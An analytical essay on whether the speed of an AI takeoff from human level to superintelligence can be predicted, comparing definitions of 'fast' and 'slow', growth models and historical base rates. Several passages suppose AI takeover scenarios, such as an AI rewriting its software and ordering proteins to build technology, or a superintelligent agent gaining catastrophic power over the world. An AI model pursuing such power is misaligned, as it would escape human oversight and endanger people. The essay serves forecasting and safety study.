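# Can the Speed of an AI Takeoff Be Predicted? Fast, Slow and the Evidence for a Duration

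## What takeoff speed is, and what "fast" and "slow" can mean

An AI takeoff is the rise of artificial intelligence from human level to superintelligence. Human-level AI can do a stated range of cognitive work as well as human professionals. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Takeoff speed describes how much calendar time passes between the two, and researchers have mostly called it "fast" or "slow".

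The length of this interval matters because it is the time in which governments, companies and safety researchers could notice what was happening and respond. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in wargames held in 2024 recommended very different policies depending on how much lead time they thought they had and how they defined artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board). The paper is a broad survey of forecasting methods from RAND, an American policy research organisation, and not a systematic review. Language models drafted most of the prose, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

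### Good's argument and the feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) made the original case for a runaway rise in machine intelligence. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could presumably design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

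Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. His premises don't imply a duration for the explosion and are compatible with one that takes a weekend or a century. To estimate the duration, a forecaster would need to know how long a machine takes to design its successor and how much better the successor is.

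Good's loop starts with a machine that is already better than every human designer. Later writers have pointed out that a weaker version of the loop starts well before that. Scott Alexander gives an example in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Suppose programmers at an AI company use a coding assistant that does 1% of the work of making the next AI system. A better assistant might do 2%, then 5%, then 50%. An AI that can do everything humans do could, by definition, do all of the work. It would also work faster than people, and the company could run millions of copies.

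The loop can also run through money and hardware. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe two paths. Better AI automates more tasks, which raises its economic impact and attracts more investment. It also speeds up chip design, which makes computing power cheaper. More investment and cheaper computing power both lead to better AI.

### When, and how long

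A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, such as Good's twentieth-century prediction. The interval is the time between two milestones. People often confuse the two, partly because "slow takeoff" sounds like a claim that advanced AI is far off.

The timeline can be long even when the interval is short. A commenter on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the debate has taken place, gave an example under the post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. In the example, AI developers could reach superintelligence simply by using more computing power, but training it takes 10^34 arithmetic operations, while the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10^33. Both numbers are very large, so both milestones may be a long way off, but the numbers differ by a factor of only about 3.3. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computing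 power used in the largest training runs grows roughly fourfold to sixfold a year. At that rate, developers would get from the first milestone to the second in eight to ten months.

The opposite combination is also possible. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that an early start followed by a gradual rise would be safest, because time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. Right or wrong, the argument only makes sense if the date, the duration and the smoothness of the rise are three separate quantities.

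### Four meanings of "fast" and "slow"

The most literal meaning is clock time. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives his three bands. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom measures from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. He chose the bands because different responses are feasible in each. For example, a legislature has time to act if a takeoff lasts decades, but not if it lasts hours. The bands are very wide, and they leave a gap, since a takeoff of three weeks is neither fast nor moderate. Most people who now say they expect a "slow" or "gradual" takeoff have a few years in mind, which Bostrom would call moderate.

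"Slow" has also come to mean continuous, with capability rising along a curve instead of jumping. The LessWrong essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes two kinds of discontinuity: a jump in how capable AI is, or a jump in how quickly it improves. Bostrom's diagram of takeoff contains two of the second kind, one when AI reaches the human baseline and the other when AI starts to do most of the work of improving itself. A continuous takeoff has neither kind of jump, but it can still be steep, and it doesn't have to last for years.

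Whether a curve counts as continuous depends on the measure and the span plotted. The same essayist notes that world output over the last 10,000 years fits a single accelerating trend, so the industrial revolution is continuous with what came before, although it looks like an explosion on a scale of millennia. The choice of measure matters for single AI systems too. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. When researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with the probabilities that the models assign to answers, the sudden transitions turned into smooth improvement. Results can also jump when the inputs change smoothly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, points out in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that the Go-playing program AlphaGo added only a little to existing techniques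 but still broke the trend in Go performance.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, shifted the question from AI systems to the world economy in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends by the time the first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise. If Y(t) is world output and s is the start of the first year over which it doubles, the takeoff is slow when Y(t+4) ≥ 2Y(t) for some t ≤ s − 4.

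Christiano's "slow" takeoff is extremely fast by ordinary standards. Doubling output in four years means growth of about 19% a year. His post *Hyperbolic growth* lists the doubling times of world output since the year 0. The doubling that ended in the year 1000 took a thousand years, the one that ended in 1860 took a hundred, and the one that ended in 1975 took fifteen, the shortest on the list. In a slow takeoff, output would double almost four times as fast as that. A fast takeoff, in which the economy skips the intermediate stage, has few precedents. Daniel Kokotajlo, for the research group AI Impacts, searched history for cases where output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. The beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, seems to be one, though the records are sparse. The three centuries after 1300 come close but don't strictly qualify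 because of an earlier doubling.

The test reflects Christiano's expectation that weaker AI will already have changed the world a great deal by the time very powerful AI arrives. Yudkowsky does not accept output as a fair measure of their disagreement. He expects growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI abruptly ends human civilisation, so the years of extreme growth in Christiano's fast scenario would never occur. His reason is that greater capability does not automatically increase output. He says scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little.

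A less dramatic problem is arithmetical. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. AI's part can grow steadily for years before it is large enough to noticeably affect the total. If it begins at one ten-thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows at 3%, total output grows by about 4% in the second year, 11% in the third, 78% in the fourth and more than 400% in the fifth. The first one-year doubling begins early in the fourth year, when output has risen by only about a quarter over the previous four years. The takeoff is therefore fast on Christiano's test, even though AI's growth rate never changed. If AI's part grew at a lower constant rate, the takeoff could count as slow.

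In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo objects to measuring takeoff speed by GDP. His main worry is that people will probably lose the ability to influence the outcome before any acceleration in output. This objection is strong if the aim is to estimate how long people have to act, but weaker for Christiano's question of whether AI will have visibly changed the world by the time it becomes dangerous.

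The last meaning concerns concentration, or whether a single AI project pulls ahead of everyone else or the whole economy speeds up together. This was the main issue in the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson disputed that one AI system could grow fast enough, across a broad range of tasks, to overtake the rest of the world, though he did not deny that an economy run on AI would grow faster than the present one. He argued partly that humans would use AI systems and learn from them, so the rest of the world would speed up too. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano later took over the gradualist side from Hanson.

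The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* sorts five authors by whether they expect large changes to the world beforehand, an intelligence explosion, a sudden lead in AI for one project, and a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough for one project to prevail over all the others). Yudkowsky expects all but the first. Christiano expects only the first two, so his "slow" takeoff still includes an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo expects no sudden lead but thinks one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage, so a continuous takeoff does not rule out power concentrating in one project. According to the page, this combination may be unstable, since a project with that much power could soon produce a sudden lead.

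### Three hard cases

The four meanings disagree about particular scenarios, so they are not different descriptions of one thing. The first scenario in the table is a smooth rise from human level to superintelligence in three months. In the second, AI gradually speeds up AI research, so the world reaches every milestone earlier than it would with a "fast" takeoff. The last is an overnight jump to human level followed by a ten-year plateau.

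| Meaning | Smooth rise in three months | "Slow" but earlier at every milestone | Jump, then ten-year plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time (Bostrom) | Moderate | Moderate, if it takes a few years | Slow |
| Continuity | Smooth | Smooth | Sharp |
| Order of events (Christiano) | Depends on the years before human level | Probably slow | Probably slow |
| Concentration | Depends on the leader's head start | Probably spread out | One project at first |

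Someone using Christiano's vocabulary might call the three-month rise slow because it is continuous, which would badly mislead a minister. Under Christiano's actual test, the length of the rise does very little to determine the answer. The takeoff was slow if weaker AI had already spread widely enough to double world output over four years, and fast if companies had barely deployed it. Concentration depends on how the three months compare with the gap between competitors. If all projects follow the same curve, a project three months ahead reaches superintelligence just as its nearest rival reaches human level, while a project one week ahead always has a rival close behind.

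The second case follows from the feedback loop. Suppose that reaching human-level AI would take thirty years of unaided research. In one world, AI gives researchers increasing help along the way, so they reach human level in fifteen years, and superintelligence follows three years later. In the other, AI doesn't help until the very end, so researchers reach human level in year thirty, and superintelligence follows within a week. The takeoff in the first world lasts about 150 times as long, but that world reaches superintelligence twelve years sooner.

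Christiano similarly wrote in his essay that slow takeoff seems to mean a larger impact from AI, sooner. Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous. He argued that people who expect slow takeoff usually expect large impacts later than he does, counting from the present. Their impacts are "earlier" only relative to the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable, which depends on what one believes about how AI scales. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* holds the difficulty of the research constant, so gradual acceleration must bring every milestone forward. But someone who expects gradual progress may also think there is more research left to do, which could make the milestones come later.

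Some researchers expect something like this plateau. Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" position, in which a decade or more might pass between AI that can fully automate research and development and superintelligence, because returns to better algorithms diminish or because hardware, data or theoretical insight hold progress back. A jump at the start of such a decade would justify warnings about sudden change, but Bostrom's bands would still class the takeoff as slow. Ten years would also give output time to double over a four-year period, though this is likely rather than certain, since factories in the United States took two to four decades to get sector-wide productivity gains from electricity.

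### Where the clock starts and stops

Even people who measure takeoff only in clock time can disagree by years about its length, because they measure between different points. *Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?* gives an illustrative timeline in which computers match a "village idiot" in 2050, the average human in 2054 and Einstein in 2055, and by 2060 are as far beyond Einstein as he is beyond the village idiot. The essay counts six years from the average human to superintelligence. The same trajectory takes ten years if measured from the village idiot, or five if measured from Einstein.

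*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, contains one of the best-known estimates. It measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find the necessary changes profitable and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. "Automate" means that there is also enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires. Davidson estimates that AI at the 20% point could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms deployed it wherever doing so was profitable.

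Bostrom's interval begins roughly where Davidson's ends, when AI can do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. A forecaster could therefore call one interval slow and the other fast without contradiction. Davidson treats them separately, and his best guesses were about three years for his own interval and less than one year for the time from AGI to superintelligence. He concentrates on the earlier interval because he thinks people disagree more about the time from AI that falls short of humans but has a huge impact to AI that equals them.

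This difference is easy to miss. Sarma and colleagues first describe Davidson's model as estimating the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems, which is Bostrom's interval, and later as covering the period from AI that slightly accelerates research to AI that can fully replace human researchers. Neither matches the period covered by his headline figure of three years, so a reader who combined that figure with either description would get the wrong forecast.

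Davidson calls his starting point "fairly arbitrary". He rejected 5% because a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could reach it, and 50% because AI might already be transforming the economy by then. He also considered measuring from the year world output grows at 5% to the year it grows at 30%. That would be easy to observe, but bottlenecks could keep output flat while AI capabilities grew extremely fast. Counting tasks is also imperfect, because the share AI can do is hard to establish in practice and the economy keeps adding new tasks. The result also depends on which tasks are counted. The same simulation gives a longer interval for tasks in software and hardware research than for tasks in the economy at large.

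Bostrom's starting point has a different defect. There may be no single moment when AI reaches "human level", because the abilities of AI systems are uneven. Sarma and colleagues cite a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants who used the language model GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its range, but substantially worse work on tasks outside it. They also cite a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to score AI systems against a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5, its successor, 57%, with severe deficits in some basic areas such as long-term memory.

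An AI with such a profile reaches human level at different times for different kinds of task, and the dates may be years apart. By the time it catches up with professionals at its worst task, it may be far beyond them at most others. Takeoff therefore takes longer if measured from the first of these dates than from the last, when much of the rise to superintelligence has already happened. Commenters on LessWrong already disagree about whether takeoff has begun. Some point to AI speeding up programming and mathematics, while others point to the lack of any sign that the world economy is doubling in four years.

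Written definitions do not remove the ambiguity. OpenAI's founding charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Some forecasters require AI to match a typical worker in most professions, and others require it to match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047. The median date for "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later. These dates are forecasts of arrival, not of takeoff speed, and they are sensitive to how the surveyors framed the questions. But an interval that started at one of these milestones would differ from one that started at the other.

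It also matters whether a milestone concerns what AI can do or how it has affected the world. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. An interval that starts with a capability in a laboratory and ends with a change in economic statistics mixes the pace of research with the pace of adoption.

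### Proposals to replace the labels

The confusion has produced a long argument about vocabulary. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* describes first taking "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes longer on the calendar, then finding that people were using it for a smooth one. The post weakly expects a smooth takeoff to arrive sooner, for the reason in the second hard case. Its main concern is that policymakers new to the subject will hear "slow" and conclude that they have plenty of time.

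The post recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", which have a longer history in the field. Either pair would stop people from mistaking a claim about the shape of progress for a claim about its date, but wouldn't help with the three-month case, which is smooth but very short. Several commenters disliked the connotations. One wrote that "smooth" and "soft" suggest a gentle change that gives ordinary people time to adjust, whereas a takeoff that is smooth on a researcher's graph could look abrupt to everyone else.

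"Short" and "long" would describe the duration directly. A commenter who favoured these terms argued that the key quantity is the time between the first AI useful enough to be transformative and the first that is very generally superhuman, and that even a smooth process can get from one to the other in almost no time. A practical objection is that "long takeoff" sounds too much like "long timelines", so the new terms might recreate the old mistake. Other proposals cover the remaining meanings. "External" and "internal" would separate progress that runs through the wider economy from self-improvement inside a few AI systems. "Concentrated" and "distributed" would return the focus to the 2008 debate, and the commenter who suggested them thinks many answers to why speed matters come down to the distribution of power.

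All of these are still pairs of words, and one commenter thought this was their basic flaw. For some people a slow takeoff lasts more than ten years, and for others more than six months. Some would start the clock when AI doubles the speed of AI research, others when AI makes it ten times faster, and some would stop the clock only near the limits of possible intelligence. Another commenter defended "fast" and "slow" as shorthand for a continuous scale, which is reasonable as long as everyone uses the same scale. Stating the unit, as in a "months-long takeoff" or a "years-long takeoff", would be a modest improvement because it gives a rough duration, though it doesn't specify when the takeoff starts and ends.

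The more demanding proposal is to name a start and an end and give a number for the time between them. The commenter who proposed this cares most about the time from "wakeup", when senior government officials first grasp what is coming, to the first set of AI systems that could take over the world if they tried. Governments might take unprecedented action during that period. As the commenter concedes, both milestones are vague, and they depend on what AI can do, who is in government and how well its institutions work.

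## Why a duration does not follow from plausible arguments

Few participants in the takeoff debate have specified a start, an end and the length of time between them. Most have given reasons why AI might improve quickly or slowly once it reaches human level. These are plausibility arguments, which give reasons to think that a mechanism exists, or that it pushes in a certain direction, without attaching magnitudes to it. Many of them are sound, but they don't imply how long a takeoff would last. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion.

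1. A plausibility argument shows that a mechanism exists, or which way it pushes.
2. The length of the interval depends on magnitudes: how much improvement separates the two milestones, and how fast AI improves at each point between them.
3. The same mechanisms, pushing the same way, are compatible with intervals that differ by orders of magnitude.
4. Therefore neither "a fast takeoff is plausible" nor "a slow takeoff is plausible" yields a length.

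If you know only that a savings account pays compound interest, you can tell that the balance will grow by more each year, but not how long it will take to double. Doubling takes about seven years at 10% interest and about seventy at 1%. The durations in growth models of AI also depend on the values assumed, and they differ by much more.

Plausible arguments don't establish how long a takeoff would take, but some durations may still be more likely than others, and an estimate may still be possible. The arguments are also useful because they can suggest mechanisms that a forecaster might not otherwise think to measure.

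### Reasons to expect a short interval

Once a company has trained an AI that can do research, it can run many copies, so research labour could grow much faster than it does when companies have to hire and train people. How much this would speed up research depends on how much the extra copies add. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, sketches a pessimistic case in which the easy discoveries are gone and the work accomplished grows only with the logarithm of the number of minds. Going from a thousand copies to a million would then double the output, rather than multiply it by a thousand as it would if output rose in proportion to the number of copies.

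An AI may also think faster than a person, but how much this speeds up research depends on the share of a project's time spent thinking. The argument from speed of thought does not establish that share. Suppose that an AI thinks a hundred times as fast as a human researcher, while everything else, such as waiting for results, takes as long as before. If thinking takes up half of a project's time, the project finishes about twice as fast. If thinking takes up 99% of the time, it finishes about fifty times as fast.

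Another argument concerns spare hardware, often called a hardware overhang. If the first human-level AI needs only a little of the computing power available to its developers, they can quickly run it on far more. James Fodor, who wrote a five-part critique of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, doubts that much would be left over, because researchers with a promising system would already be using all the hardware they could. A reader commenting under *Superintelligence 6* objects similarly to Bostrom's idea that a new human-level AI could learn a great deal by reading the internet, because the AI would probably have read most of it before reaching human level. Perhaps weaker AI systems cannot use such resources at all and the ability to use them arrives suddenly, but that suddenness would itself need explaining. If spare hardware does exist, using it up gives a single boost, and a forecaster would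 need to know how much hardware there is and how much capability it would add.

Bostrom also suggests that the range of human intelligence, from the village idiot to Einstein, may be narrow compared with the range of possible minds. Fodor replies that this concerns distance, and that researchers might take a long time to cross even a small gap.

Recursive improvement, the loop that Good described, is the most important mechanism in the arguments for a fast takeoff. But the loop can run at any pace, depending on how much each round gains and how long it takes. If the gains shrink quickly enough, improvement levels off.

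Fodor calls Bostrom's arguments circular, because each leads to a fast takeoff only if some part of the process is already fast. In one of them, a single lagging component holds an AI back, and the AI's overall performance leaps when that component catches up. The leap takes days only if the component improves within days, and Bostrom gives no reason to expect that. "Circular" is somewhat harsh, since the arguments do describe ways in which a fast takeoff could happen. But Fodor is right that the speed itself needs separate support.

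### Reasons to expect a long interval

Fodor's own arguments have the same gap. He thinks it is absurd that AI could go from clearly below human level to far above it in days or hours, because scientific and engineering projects never move at that pace. The parts of a complex AI need trial and error before they work well together. Many algorithms don't run much faster on more processors, because their steps must run in order. New technologies need physical experiments and prototypes, and then factories, which take years to build.

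These points are strong evidence against a takeoff of hours, but all of them could be true whether takeoff lasted eight months or thirty years. Distinguishing between the two would require knowing how many experiments must be done in sequence and how long each takes. The point about factories also concerns a different interval. Fodor uses it to argue that an AI could not quickly gain power over the world even if it had become superintelligent overnight, so the delay he describes could begin after takeoff has ended.

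Another common reason to expect a long interval is that scientific discoveries take more work once researchers have made the easier ones. El Louadi (2025) offers a polemical version of this argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He reports that annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2021 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 percentage points to 3.6. He also points out that the error of language models falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, with no sign of a sudden acceleration.

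The test scores are weak evidence, since gains must shrink as models approach 100%. The smooth curves relate performance to inputs, so they don't show how quickly the inputs, or developers' efficiency in using them, would grow if AI did the research. El Louadi's data also end in the third quarter of 2025. He concludes that an intelligence explosion remains speculative, and he gives no duration for the slower course he expects.

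Even if each improvement is harder than the last, progress slows down only if difficulty grows faster than research capacity. If every step takes twice as much work as the one before but research capacity triples with each step, then each step takes two-thirds as long as the previous one. If capacity grows by only 50%, each step takes a third longer.

Technologies usually improve gradually, which is a reason to doubt that AI will leap from human level to superintelligence in one step. But gradual progress can still be fast, so this pattern is even weaker evidence for how long a takeoff would last.

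### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom tried to bring these considerations together in one formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the optimization power applied to it, divided by its recalcitrance:

dI/dt = O / R

Here, I is the system's intelligence and t is time. Optimization power, O, is the effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance, R, is how hard the system is to improve, so when R is high, a lot of effort produces little gain.

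Bostrom then argues that optimization power should rise as a promising project attracts people and money, and rise faster after what he calls the crossover, the point from which most of the effort comes from the AI itself. He thinks recalcitrance will probably fall or stay steady around human level, for example because of spare hardware or data the AI hasn't yet read. *Superintelligence 6* reports his conclusion that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he can't exclude a slow one. By his definitions, this means a takeoff would likely last anywhere from minutes to years, but could possibly last decades.

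The formula could yield a duration if O and R had units. Suppose that O is the size of the research workforce, counted in human researchers or their equivalent, and R is the number of researcher-years needed for each unit of improvement. Dividing O by R gives units of improvement per year. The length of the interval is then

T = ∫ (R / O) dI,

taken from the starting milestone to the end milestone. If the workforce stays constant, this is simply the total work divided by the number of workers. If superintelligence lies a million researcher-years beyond human level, a workforce equivalent to 100,000 researchers gets there in ten years, and one equivalent to ten million gets there in about five weeks. Bostrom's claims about direction fit both cases, since optimization power could rise and recalcitrance fall from any starting values.

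Intelligence has no agreed unit either. Another reader commenting under *Superintelligence 6* asks whether a computer is twice as smart if it calculates twice as many square roots in the same time, or smarter by a fixed amount if it predicts the weather a few days further ahead. The choice of unit can change the shape of the curve. If each extra day of forecast takes ten times as much computation, computation must grow exponentially for the forecast range to grow steadily.

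The choice of scale matters less for the duration, because the interval between two milestones is the same on any scale if the forecaster uses the same one for I and R. A forecaster therefore doesn't need a unit of intelligence if the milestones are clear and there is an estimate of the work between them, but Bostrom doesn't give such an estimate.

Another weakness of the formula is that the same fact can go into either term. A faster chip could count as more optimization power or as lower recalcitrance. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* gives an example. The price of computing power has fallen exponentially, which looks like low recalcitrance, but production has grown exponentially too. In many industries with falling costs, production doubles faster than costs halve. The progress may therefore reflect growing effort on a problem that isn't getting any easier.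 According to the essay, the evidence for falling recalcitrance is ambiguous, and returns often diminish as people keep optimizing the same system.

One reader of Bostrom's chapter objected at the time, in a comment under *Superintelligence 6*, that its arguments were too qualitative to show that anything unusual would happen. The reader didn't claim that Bostrom was wrong. But effort on all sorts of projects increases without any of them coming to rival the rest of the world, and the reader thought that to show AI would be different, Bostrom needed to say how large the increase would be and where the crossover would fall.

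### What Yudkowsky left to be measured

Yudkowsky, who expects a very fast takeoff, had already asked for numbers a year before Bostrom's book came out. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is about what he calls returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can become more intelligent by using its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. Yudkowsky asks how much it gains relative to what it puts in, and whether it can keep reinvesting those gains.

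He introduces the question with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, releasing more neutrons that can split more atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron produces is called k. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. In Fermi's reactor k reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

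The reaction was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released with a delay. Without these, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. At that value of k, doubling takes about 1,160 generations of neutrons in either case, but a generation takes about 1,200 times as long when the reaction depends on the delayed neutrons. Physicists therefore can't calculate the speed from the return on each round, even when they know it to four decimal places, unless they also know how long a round takes.

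Yudkowsky stresses that he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium isn't intelligent. His own point is that Fermi could predict what the reactor would do because he understood neutrons, whereas nobody understands cognition that well. He does use k as a metaphor to compare three positions on AI:

| Return on reinvestment | Why someone might expect it | Yudkowsky's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1 ("fizzle") | Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computation | Life goes on much as before, for centuries |
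| k slightly above 1 ("combustion") | The world economy has reinvested its discoveries for decades and grown roughly exponentially | The economy speeds up gradually, until it doubles every month to every year |
| k well above 1, with short rounds ("explosion") | AI can improve its own mind, which humans never could | An AI rewrites its software, then orders proteins from laboratories to build new technology |

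The pace of each illustration depends on something other than k, the return on reinvestment. In the explosion example, Yudkowsky mentions that some laboratories deliver within 72 hours. If they took six months, k would be the same, but the scenario would take much longer.

Yudkowsky favors an explosion, partly because of evidence from human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This suggests that intelligence did not become drastically harder to improve as it approached the human level. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Even if it is correct, it only describes how the difficulty changed over one stretch of evolution. It gives no rate for converting a million years of natural selection into months of AI research, and improving intelligence could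 become harder or easier above the human level.

He proposes three steps for doing better. Researchers would first translate each position into explicit curves that relate investment to output, and state which historical facts the curves must fit. They would then build a common model containing all of these curves, so everyone could see which assumptions lead to which outcomes. Finally, they would assign probabilities to the curves, update them on the historical evidence, and test how much the answers change when the model changes slightly.

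Even then, he expected mostly yes-or-no answers to a few questions. He was confident that an explosion would happen but did not claim to know its rate. He expected even less of an answer about when advanced AI would arrive, because the date depends on many uncertain quantities. He remarked that "a predictable number times an unpredictable number is an unpredictable number", and this applies equally well to the duration of a takeoff.

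The most relevant question Yudkowsky left open is how steep the self-improvement curve is close to human level. AI might still be accelerating when it reaches that level, or it might already have used up the easy improvements. He thought that new information about this could reasonably turn up, and that it would show whether the world has any time to react once people notice what is happening. He also wanted to know whether early growth would be smooth or jerky, and how the value of smarter researchers compares with that of a thousand times as much computing power. He doubted that strong data on the last question would become available.

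### Can arguments at least set bounds?

Plausibility arguments can set bounds on a takeoff's duration without giving an exact length. If a takeoff requires at least one training run, and a training run takes three months, then the takeoff lasts at least three months, which would rule out Bostrom's fast band. How useful such bounds are depends on how tight they can be.

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a computational scientist at the drug company Pfizer, develops the most detailed argument of this kind. He argues that intelligence helps an agent choose which hypotheses to test but doesn't make the tests themselves faster. For example, he notes that a promising drug still needs years of clinical trials, and that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012.

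Luuk tests the idea in a simulation. An agent searches among hypotheses, some productive and some useless, and each test takes a fixed time. A number β stands for intelligence. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the hypotheses is productive, the chance that a given test succeeds is

β + (1 − β)r.

When almost all hypotheses are useless, r is close to zero and the chance is close to β. An agent with a β of 0.9, which Luuk calls superintelligent, is then about nine times as fast as a "regular" agent with a β of 0.1. The advantage is smaller when more hypotheses are productive.

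Luuk derives a "fast-takeoff dilemma" from this. If the remaining problems are easy, intelligence hardly matters. In his easiest scenario, the regular agent takes 22 units of time and the superintelligent one 12, a speedup of 1.8. When he adds three useless hypotheses for every real one, the regular agent needs 98 units and the superintelligent one 13, a speedup of 7.5. So intelligence gives a large advantage only when there are many wrong ideas to avoid. In the physical sciences, problems like that also require slow experiments. When Luuk makes each physical test take 100 times as long as a digital one, the superintelligent agent needs 979 units instead of 10.5. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff through physical discoveries must therefore explain how the experiments could finish in time.

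That is a fair demand, but it doesn't tightly bound the interval. The units are arbitrary, so the 979 units, which amount to about ten tests in a row, would take about ten days if a test took a day and ten years if it took a year. The ninefold ceiling is also an assumption, because it follows directly from the β values Luuk chose. With a β of 0.009 for the weaker agent, the ceiling would be a hundredfold.

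The assumption that every test takes the same time, which Luuk calls his strongest, matters even more. He argues that better experimental methods would themselves have to be tested at the old speed, but each method needs testing only once and can speed up every test after that. If each test led to an improvement that halved the length of the next, ten tests would take less than twice as long as the first, instead of ten times as long. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that his simulation leaves this out.

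Luuk's argument also covers a different period from takeoff. Takeoff is the rise from human level to superintelligence, while Luuk's chain of events begins once a superintelligent agent exists and covers the time it then needs to gain catastrophic power over the world. The agent's intelligence would increase during takeoff, but β stays constant in the simulation. Luuk argues that discoveries which open up new hypotheses play the part of self-improvement, but they don't make the agent better at choosing. Much of AI research also consists of writing and running software, and Luuk concedes that his argument is weakest in purely digital domains.

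We can still calculate a lower bound by multiplying the number of tests that must follow one another by the shortest time a test can take. If superintelligence requires one three-month training run, the bound is three months, and if it requires eight in succession, the bound is two years. But nobody knows the number of runs in advance, and some improvements to AI systems don't require a new run.

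People can also raise the bound deliberately. When Luuk adds ten points at which a digital agent must wait for authorisation, the superintelligent agent takes about five times as long to finish, while the regular agent takes only 1.6 times as long. So the length of a real takeoff may depend partly on rules that don't exist yet.

Arguments for a fast takeoff are even less able to set an upper bound on its duration. A single slow step that nobody can skip could take any length of time, however fast an AI thinks and however many copies of it there are.

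### Base rates from history

Large jumps in technological progress do happen, but they are rare. AI Impacts, which published Kokotajlo's search for sudden doublings in world output, also studied discontinuities in dozens of technological trends. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equaled. It found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons.

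This is a base rate for jumps, but the interval could be short without a jump. A smooth rise from human level to superintelligence in three months need not count as a discontinuity. "A century of progress" also describes how far a technology jumped relative to its old trend, not how long the jump took. The study is therefore much more relevant to whether AI will jump past human level in one step than to how long a gradual rise would last.

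The base rate also depends on what counts as one technology. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, so a jump there is unsurprising. The field of flight in general, including balloons and airships, was already quite crowded. Progress usually looks more erratic in a narrow field than in a broad one, because a broad field averages over many efforts. Someone who expects a jump in AI can always suppose it will come from a narrow field that few people are watching.

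Past changes in economic growth seem more relevant. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the disagreements about AI risk in a software model, uses the agricultural and industrial revolutions as precedents. If the next transition speeds up growth by a similar factor, the economy might double every few days or weeks. Hanson also extrapolated from earlier growth transitions and, according to Yudkowsky, predicted a doubling time of between a month and a year. The two estimates differ by up to a hundredfold, which is unsurprising with so few transitions to learn from.

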